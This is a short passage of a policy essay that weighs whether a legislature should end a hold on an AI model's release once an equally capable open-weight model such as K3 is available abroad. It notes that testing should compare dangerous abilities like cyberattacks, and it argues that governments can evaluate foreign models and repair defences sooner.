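A legislature could end a hold on a model's release once an equally capable open-weight model is available elsewhere. Testers would have to compare the models' dangerous abilities rather than their general scores, since K3 nearly matched the best closed models at office work but not at cyberattacks. Ending the hold would spare domestic developers a pointless delay. But it would also let the most permissive country set the limit for everyone, and the permitted level of danger would rise with each more dangerous model released there.

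The weak version of the argument still largely holds, because a government can test a model from any country and defend against it. British and American officials could assess K3 within a week because both governments had started building testing bodies in 2023. Hospitals and banks need the same repairs whether an attacker downloads a model from an American company or a Chinese one. If foreign releases are likely and nobody at home can delay them, those repairs have to start sooner.
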